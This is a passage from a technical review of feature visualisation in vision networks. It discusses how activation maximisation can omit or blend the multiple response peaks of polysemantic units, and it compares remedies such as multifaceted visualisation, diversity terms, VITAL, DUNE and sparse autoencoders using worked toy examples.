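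However, the high activations are weak evidence of mixing. One autoencoder feature, described in the study as having a single meaning, also reached 10.6, compared with the usual 3 to 4. A search that can change every part of an image will probably exceed the activations for ordinary pictures whether the unit has one feature or several. Channel 25 isn't clearly polysemantic either, because its strongest training pictures were all animals. It may respond to fur or to animal parts in general, and the fragments would then show the range of one broad feature. The study also relied on visual judgement of the images and covered only one layer, so it can't show how often single channels produce blends.

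### How often people recognise an object

Gale and colleagues measured how readable optimised images are for many AlexNet units. For each unit, they used the image generator to make 100 images, with a term in the objective that encouraged variety, and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. Five or six people judged each of the 3,299 panels, deciding whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, naming it. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as a "no".

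| | Last convolutional layer (conv5) | First fully connected layer (fc6) | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Given name matches the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Given name matches the class with the highest mean | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

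The last two rows cover only the units that reached 80%. Only about 11 units in conv5 did, so the percentages for that layer are very uncertain. In the panel for one of these units, participants saw dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean was "monitor".

If every conv5 panel had the same 21.7% chance of a "yes" from each person, about 0.8% of panels would reach 80% "yes" answers by luck. The observed 4.3% is well above that, so some hidden units produce recognisable objects, but not many.

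The other 96% of hidden units are not necessarily mixed. About 41% of the output units also fell short of 80%, even though training assigned one class to each of them. An unreadable image can result from a poor search, an unsuitable prior or a feature that people have no name for. The instructions also excluded units that respond to a single texture. A panel with lipstick in half of its images and boars in the other half would also count as a "no", though it would describe a mixed unit quite accurately.

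The output units allow a rough estimate of how many hidden units respond to one kind of object. If such hidden units were as readable as the output units, they would make up about 7% of conv5 units (4.3/59.3) and 5% of fc6 units. The real shares could be higher, because the method may suit output units better. The test can't separate the remaining units into mixed units, texture units and units for which the search failed.

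### Optimised images compared with photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict a unit's responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. They were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

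A second experiment varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 64% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it rose to 72% and 91%, so additional photographs helped more than additional optimised images. Omitted peaks could explain this, because nine searches may find much the same peak, while nine photographs may come from several. But photographs are also easier to recognise, which would give them an advantage even for a unit with one peak. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the channels people found difficult tended to have diverse reference images or features that don't match human concepts, an observation that fits both explanations.

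If optimised images isolate the cause of a response, they should be most useful for predicting how covering part of a photograph changes that response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different region, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. Accuracy was about 67% with either optimised images or photographs as references, so the photographs' advantage disappeared in this test without optimised images gaining one. Accuracy was 60% with no references, so much of the performance didn't come from knowledge of the unit.

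Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the comparison to 767 units from nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in every network where they compared the two, which excludes the two vision transformers. When they made the test harder by choosing even slightly less extreme photographs for the final question, accuracy with optimised references fell almost to chance.

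A mixed unit might explain that drop, because the references would show lipstick while the less extreme photographs might show boars. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel consider this unlikely because the activations across the dataset formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of strong responses. But a histogram of activations doesn't show how many peaks a unit has in image space. If lipstick photographs give activations between 5 and 15 and boar photographs between 4 and 14, both may fall in one smooth tail.

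Participants in all these tests may be able to use a shortcut. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that a unit doesn't respond to corn, so a participant can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. This shortcut probably works better with photographs than with optimised images, so it may account for part of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because participants still did better with photographs when Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating references.

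### What a maximum leaves undetermined

The premise about the viewer describes a habit that a careful viewer can avoid. An optimised image is good evidence that the unit responds to that image, but poor evidence about how it responds to anything else. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves this limit for arbitrary neural networks. Even a viewer who knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and the exact value of both, has no guarantee of correctly predicting the activation for any new image, or even of telling whether it will be closer to the highest or the lowest value.

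The one-number toy unit shows why. Removing its boar peak leaves 10·exp(−(x+2)²), a unit with the same best image and a maximum that differs by about a millionth. But for an image of a boar, the original unit gives 9 and the new one gives practically 0. The theorem concerns guarantees, so optimised images may still often be informative about the units that training produces. The 82% accuracy in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggests that they are, at least for extreme cases.

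Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether a network processes optimised images in the same way as photographs. They took images optimised for GoogLeNet's output units and compared the activations these produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations were only about as similar as those of two photographs from different classes. They became more similar only in later layers. Each output unit represents one class, so mixing several classes can't explain this difference. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always combining them with photographs.

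Someone with access to a network can also alter its optimised images while barely changing its performance on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues first demonstrated this, and Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) found in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that it is possible without changing the network's architecture. Even in an untampered network, therefore, a unit's behaviour on photographs places few limits on which image the search produces.

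### Clearer images and sets of images

Newer methods produce images that are much easier to read. In a study where 58 participants rated how well images fitted a word or a set of strongly activating photographs, images from *VITAL* (2025) received about ten times as many high ratings as those from earlier methods. They also did better when people described them in their own words. The low readability that Gale and colleagues found in 2020 may therefore partly reflect the methods of the time.

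Making an optimised image more readable doesn't solve the problem of several peaks, and may hide it. A prior that favours realistic images penalises a blend such as a boar wearing lipstick. If the penalty is greater than 9 in the additive toy unit, optimisation produces a clear picture of one feature instead of the blend. The strangeness of the blend might have made a viewer suspicious, whereas the clear picture is convincing but omits half of what the unit responds to.

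*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many researchers now study directions, which are weighted combinations of units, because single neurons are so often polysemantic. Researchers can optimise an image for a direction in the same way as for a unit, because a direction also gives one number per image to maximise. That number can also have several peaks.

Another response is to replace the single best image with a sample. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe activation maximisation as "mode-seeking", meaning that it heads for one high point, and argue that an explanation should show how a feature changes the whole distribution of natural images. They propose drawing images with a probability proportional to

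p(x) × exp(β × f(x)),

where p(x) is how common the image is among natural images and β sets how strongly the sample favours high activations.

Suppose all values of x are equally common in the one-number toy unit. With β = 1, about 72% of the sample comes from the lipstick peak and 28% from the boar peak, so a viewer would soon see both. With β = 5, more than 99% comes from the lipstick peak. A sample that favours high activations too strongly can therefore omit the lower peak almost as completely as a single image does.

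## Ways to show each response peak separately

A single optimised image of a mixed unit can omit one of its features or blend several, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. Some researchers have changed the search to return several images. Others show photographs instead, or split the unit into simpler parts before visualising them.

### Starting from each kind of image

Nguyen and colleagues give the search a separate starting point for each kind of picture that excites the unit. They call this multifaceted feature visualisation, and it has six steps:

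1. Collect pictures that excite the unit. For an output unit, use the roughly 1,300 training pictures of its class. For a hidden unit, use the top 2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which is 1,000.
2. Run each picture through the network and record the activations of a whole layer, such as the 4,096 units of a fully connected one.
3. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map.
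4. Divide the map into k clusters with K-means.
5. Average the 15 pictures nearest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Start activation maximisation from each of the k averages.

For the bow-tie unit, this produced ties on a white background, on one person, on two people and on cats. The averages are blurry but keep the layout of colours and some faint outlines. The search often doesn't follow the outlines and draws the object at a different size, so the colours may lead it to one kind of image. Averages of 15 pictures worked better than single pictures or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

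The method prevents omission in the one-number toy unit, which has a peak of 10 for lipstick and one of 9 for wild boars. A cluster average lies near each peak, so starting a search from each average finds both peaks. The method doesn't prevent blending in the additive toy unit, because every starting point still leads to a boar wearing lipstick. The same problem may explain the blends that Nguyen and colleagues saw for hidden units in the fully connected layers, such as a turtle combined with a scuba diver. They also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the starting image's activations, but it brought no improvement in preliminary experiments.

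Choosing the number of clusters, k, is an unsolved problem. Nguyen and colleagues set k to 10 by hand, and a poor choice can hide a peak even when its pictures are in the set. Suppose a unit's top 1,000 pictures lie along a line on the map, with 450 close-ups of lipstick at position 0, 450 faces wearing lipstick at position 4 and 100 boars at position 10. K-means minimises the total squared distance between the pictures and their cluster centres. With k = 2, grouping the boars with the faces gives a total of 2,945, while grouping the faces with the lipstick close-ups gives 3,600, so k-means puts the boars with the faces. The 15 pictures nearest to the centre of that cluster are all faces, so no search starts from a boar. Setting k to 3 solves the problem here, but a large k will split the pictures for a unit with one peak into several clusters, whose images may look like separate features.

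### Pushing the images apart

Another approach is to optimise several images together and reward them for being different. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this in 2017, using a measure of texture to compare the images. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They start from a batch of noise images and maximise

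Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ × min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where a is the unit's activation and P is the probability that a model of natural images gives to the picture. The distance d compares the activations that two images produce in the preceding layer. The last term contains only the smallest distance between any two images in the batch.

Rewarding the average distance instead would let images bunch together. Suppose four images can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing them evenly gives only 0.56, although it covers the range much better. The smallest distance is 0 in the first arrangement and 0.33 in the second.

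A larger λ makes the images more varied but lowers their activations. Cadena and colleagues therefore double λ repeatedly, from 0.02 to 20.48, and keep the largest value at which the average activation is still above 90% of the maximum.

They first tested the method on a model of a complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. Every position of the bands gave at least 80% of the maximum response, but one was slightly better than the rest. Without the diversity term, four of six searches ended at that position, so it was hard to see from the images that the cell responds to every position, which is its most important property. With a suitable λ, the six images spread evenly over all positions.

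In one early layer of the classifier VGG-19, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit, and lowered the activation by at most 10%. The images varied much less for units in a network with random weights. One trained unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another responded to circles of many colours and sizes in the lower half of its field of view.

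Each of these units responds to a continuous range of images, so the search can move between them without passing through a region of low activation. Separate peaks are harder to find. In the one-number toy unit, two images at the lipstick peak have a total activation of 20, and one image at each peak gives 19. The peaks are 4 apart, so any λ above about 0.25 makes the separated pair score higher. But gradient ascent may not find that pair if both images start near the lipstick peak, because the diversity term would have to push one of them down a slope as steep as 8.6. The far side of the boar peak is never steeper than 7.7, so a λ large enough to move the image off the lipstick peak would also push it past the boar peak. With small steps and a fixed λ, the images still need to start on different sides of the low region between the peaks.

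A diversity term doesn't prevent blending either. In the additive toy unit, the blend has an activation of 19 and lipstick alone has 10. Their average is 14.5, or 76% of the maximum, so the 90% rule excludes the pair. The method would return several images of a boar wearing lipstick, with different details.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

*VITAL* searches for an image whose activations in several layers resemble those of 50 reference photographs, instead of maximising activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. The method sorts each channel's activations and compares the sorted lists. For example, if a channel gives 3, 0 and 5 at three positions in the new image and 9, 1 and 2 in a reference, the sorted lists are 0, 3, 5 and 1, 2, 9. Their mean squared difference is 6, and the search changes the image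 to reduce it. This comparison discourages repetition, because repeating an eye all over the image would give a channel that responds to eyes more high values than it has in real photographs.

The method also weights activations by their relevance to the unit. For example, grass often appears behind a bird but contributes little to a unit that responds to beaks, so the weighting keeps most of the grass out of the image.

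ResNet50 classified 99.9% of *VITAL*'s images for its output units as intended, compared with 29.4% for MACO, an earlier method that maximises activation. The same study compared images for 90 hidden units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A *VITAL* image activated its unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set about 56% of the time, compared with about 26% for a MACO image. So a search for the highest activation can produce an image that activates the unit much less than existing photographs do.

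But realistic references don't prevent blending, because the method averages the sorted lists of all the references. Suppose half of a unit's references show lipstick and half show boars. If a channel for lips gives 0, 0, 8 for the lipstick pictures and 0, 0, 0 for the boars, the target becomes 0, 0, 4. The image should then contain weak evidence of lips and, by the same reasoning, of bristles. Clustering the references first would avoid this, and *VITAL* applies K-means to 1,000 patches in experiments on polysemantic units. The result then depends on the number of clusters, as in multifaceted feature visualisation.

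### Showing photographs

The simplest remedy is to omit the last two steps of multifaceted feature visualisation and show a few photographs from each cluster. This almost eliminates blending, since few photographs contain both lipstick and a boar. It also reduces omission, as long as the clusters separate the peaks. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that photographs don't show which of their details the unit uses. For example, a photograph of a stuffed pepper may excite the pepper unit only because of the pepper's skin.

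Researchers can also sample photographs from the whole range of activations, for example by dividing the range into five bands and showing ten random photographs from each. This can reveal lower peaks, but a photograph may produce a moderate activation either because it shows a second feature or because it shows the main feature small, blurred or half hidden. Clustering the photographs within each band would help to separate these cases.

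An unexpected picture may excite the unit through the same feature as the preferred class does, or through a different one. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, developed a method for checking this while studying areas of the macaque visual cortex that respond mainly to bodies but also to some objects. For each recording site, they fitted weights so that a weighted sum of a classifier's features predicted the site's responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey. For an object that excited the site, they then found the monkey picture most similar to it in the features that mattered for that prediction, and highlighted the parts of both pictures that produced the shared features.

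Suppose a site has weights of 2, 1 and 0 for a limb-like shape, fur and a grey background. The object has values of 3, 0 and 5 for these features, and the monkey picture has 2, 4 and 5. Multiplying by the weights gives 6, 0, 0 for the object and 4, 4, 0 for the monkey. The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists but not their lengths, is 0.71. All of it comes from the limb-like shape, so the method highlights only that. It leaves out the fur because the object has none, and the background because its weight is 0.

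The highlighted parts of objects resembled parts of a macaque's body, which suggests one shared feature instead of two separate peaks. However, the experiment was likely to favour this result. Lappe and colleagues fitted the weights using only monkey pictures, and used the predicted responses to choose which of 6,857 objects to show the animals. An object that excited a site through a feature absent from the monkey pictures would probably have had a low predicted response, so they would not have chosen it as a strong activator. In an artificial network, a researcher can choose pictures by the unit's actual activations. If a picture that excites the unit shares little with any picture of the preferred class, the unit probably has a second peak.

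### Directions instead of units

Another group of methods changes what researchers visualise. In 2023, O'Mahony and colleagues introduced concept vectors. Bağcı and colleagues describe these as replacing a polysemantic unit with several directions in the layer's activations, one for each concept. O'Mahony and colleagues find the directions by clustering strongly activating examples.

Suppose a layer has three units, and lipstick activates them by 10, 8 and 0 while a boar activates them by 9, 0 and 7. The first unit barely distinguishes the two. If the lipstick direction is the lipstick pattern scaled to length 1, lipstick has a value of 12.8 along it and a boar has 7.0. The ratio of lipstick to boar is 1.8 along this direction, compared with 1.1 for the first unit, so the direction is easier to interpret. But a search for the image with the highest value along this direction could still produce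 a blend, because adding a boar raises the value by up to 7.0. Removing the blend completely would require the lipstick and boar directions to be at right angles, or the search to penalise boars.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, clustered the activations of a whole layer without starting from any particular unit. They used a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and took the centre of each K-means cluster as a direction. They scored each unit and direction by the average visual similarity of its top five images. The cluster directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a simple sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference.

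Klindt and colleagues also tested whether a similarity measure could use the top images to predict which of two new pictures would activate a unit or direction more. The predictions were less accurate for new pictures with weaker activations, but they were always better for directions than for units. This advantage was largest when the measure compared only colours and smallest when it compared class labels. They limited these analyses to an early layer because the similarity measure agreed better with human judgements there.

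The higher similarity scores may come partly from the clustering itself. A cluster centre points towards a group of pictures with similar activations, so its top images tend to look alike. Bağcı and colleagues found a related effect when they built directions by clustering activations in DINOv2. The K-means directions had a coherence score of 78.6, compared with 36.2 for the original units, but the model judges ranked K-means last among the five methods in that comparison. These directions also describe the layer as a whole, so they don't show how many peaks a given unit has.

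### Splitting a unit by its inputs

PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, is based on the idea that different concepts reach a unit through different parts of the network. According to Bağcı and colleagues, it takes the examples that most activate the unit and uses K-means to group them by which earlier units caused the activation. The network doesn't change, and the groups are "virtual", so a researcher can analyse them but can't directly optimise an image for one or switch it off.

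DUNE, a method by Bağcı and colleagues, turns the groups into real subunits. It scales each response's vector of input contributions (activation times weight) to length 1, clusters the vectors and averages each cluster. It then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster.

Suppose a unit has four inputs and a bias of −1, a constant it adds to its weighted sum. Lipstick produces input activations of 4, 0, 2 and 1, and a boar produces 0, 3, 2 and 2. With the weights in the table, the unit gives 10 for lipstick and 9 for the boar.

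| Input | Weight | Scaled contribution, lipstick | Scaled contribution, boar | Weight in lipstick subunit | Weight in boar subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy red | 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bristles | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 2 |
| Dark outline | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brown patch | 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

An input's weight goes entirely to one subunit if the contribution of that subunit's concept, multiplied by a margin ρ (here 0.5), is still larger than the other concept's. For the brown patch, half of 0.30 is more than 0.12, so the boar subunit gets the whole weight. For the dark outline, half of 0.30 is less than 0.24, so the two subunits share the weight equally. The lipstick subunit's share of the weights averages 37.5%, so it gets 37.5% of the bias.

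| Picture | Lipstick subunit | Boar subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 8.625 | 1.375 | 10 |
| Boar | 0.625 | 8.375 | 9 |

The sums always equal the original unit's value before its nonlinearity, because the divided weights and biases add up to the original ones. The rest of the network therefore works exactly as before. A larger ρ gives more inputs to a single subunit, so Bağcı and colleagues try 20 values of ρ for each unit and keep the one that best separates the clusters.

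Splitting the weights can fix both omission and blending. Each subunit gets its own image, and bristles no longer raise the lipstick subunit's activation, so the search no longer favours adding them. But this works only if the unit's inputs differ between the two concepts. If a single earlier unit responds to both lipstick and boars and supplies most of the activation, the contributions look the same for both and DUNE can't separate them.

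### How well DUNE works

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on several networks. The table gives coherence scores and SIM@1, the correlation with the best single concept. The last row shows the sparse autoencoder ranked highest by the model judges in the main DINOv2 comparison.

| | DINOv2, coherence | DINOv2, SIM@1 | ConvNeXtV2, coherence | ConvNeXtV2, SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
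| Original units | 36.2 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.18 |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 0.34 | 32.7 | 0.19 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 30.4 | 0.33 |

In DINOv2, both scores improved greatly. Dividing the weights at random gave a coherence of only 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 0.13, so having more units doesn't explain the gain. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, the top images became much more alike, but a single concept predicted the subunits' activations barely better than those of the original units. These subunits may still respond to other things at lower activations.

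In a test with a vision-language model, Bağcı and colleagues switched off the subunits that supported a given object, such as a cake, and asked for a caption. At the setting that best balanced removing the object with keeping the others, 69% of captions no longer mentioned the object, and they kept 56% of the other objects in the original caption. No setting tested for the original units or the autoencoders balanced the two as well. The subunits therefore affect how the model's captions describe an object, as well as sorting images more neatly.

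DUNE works only on linear layers and on convolutions that cover a single position, so it can't yet split attention heads. It treats each unit separately, so many units may each get their own "dog" subunit. Its subunits are also rarely inactive and can have negative values, which makes weak responses hard to interpret.

DUNE does not fully solve the problem of choosing the number of clusters either. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds the number from the data, but the researcher must set the minimum cluster size, usually 1,000 examples. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted this minimum or the number of top examples to give DUNE about as many subunits as the autoencoders had features, so the number of subunits does not measure how many peaks a unit has.

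### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns features for a whole layer at once. Its encoder turns the layer's list of activations, a, into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Each d is a direction in the layer, and c is a constant. Training makes the two sides as similar as possible while keeping all but a few of the strengths at zero. Superposition is a common reason for using more features than the layer has units.

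The decoder also shows how much each feature contributes to an individual unit. If the lipstick feature has a strength of 5 and its direction has the value 2 at a unit, it adds 10 to that unit's activation. A boar feature with a strength of 3 and the same value there adds 6. A researcher can list all the features that contribute to the unit and optimise an image for each one, which addresses both omission and blending.

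Autoencoders rebuild the activations only approximately. In the DINOv2 comparison, the four autoencoders that Bağcı and colleagues selected for further tests captured 85–90% of the variance in the activations. Replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to between 81.3% and 82.9%. The rebuilt activations could be missing a unit's smaller peaks.

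Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared autoencoder features with raw channels in Stable Diffusion. Most of the channels' optimised images had been hard to interpret, but several features produced clear images of roses, cables or waterfall foam. One feature consistently gave strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training pictures that most activated it had no object or texture in common, only a diagonal composition, which was easier to overlook in those pictures than in the optimised images. Another feature gave human figures at two of the three stages of noise removal where it was most active, and nearly blank images at the third.

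Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference between features and channels to the autoencoder, but the searches differed in other ways. To make the starting images, they amplified features ten times as much as channels, and they used different penalties for each. Such settings can greatly change the result. One feature's image looked like a muddy crowd, but it showed cables under a stronger requirement that the image still activate the feature after small shifts and rotations. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also note that a single feature may still be multifaceted and so need several images too.

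### Peaks that top images miss

Most of these methods start with the pictures that activate a unit most, which may not include any from a lower peak. Suppose a training set has 1,300 pictures in each of 1,000 classes. A unit's activations on lipstick pictures follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Its activations on boar pictures have the same spread around a mean of 6, and its activations on all other pictures stay below 3. The table shows how many boar pictures to expect among the top pictures, both in this case and if the boar mean were 9.

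| Top pictures collected | Boars, if their mean is 6 | Boars, if their mean is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 700 | 820 |
| 26,000 (2%) | 1,300 | 1,300 |

When boar pictures have a mean activation of 6, none of them are in the top 50, so no clustering method can find them there. A peak only 10% lower than the highest still supplies just three of the 50 pictures, which a clustering algorithm could easily treat as outliers. The diversity method has a similar bias. A pair with one image at each peak has an average activation of 8, or 80% of the maximum, so the 90% rule excludes it.

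Collecting more pictures, such as the top 2% that Nguyen and colleagues use for hidden units, brings in every boar but also 23,400 pictures that barely activate the unit. With only ten clusters, the boars might not form a separate one. For its main DINOv2 results, DUNE used the 400,000 strongest responses out of about 2.6 million image patches, or roughly 16%. Bağcı and colleagues note that a larger number can capture more of a unit's concepts. The full procedure took 26 to 30 hours for one layer on a single processor.

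Sampling by activation works better in this example. Ten random pictures with activations between 5 and 7 would nearly all show boars. The class-wise activation profile would also reveal them, because the "wild boar" class's mean of 6 passes the half-of-maximum threshold. A researcher could then start a search from the average of 15 boar photographs, although none of them is among the top 50. The profile wouldn't help if the second feature were a watermark that appears in a few pictures of every class, but a sample from the middle of the activation range could still reveal it.
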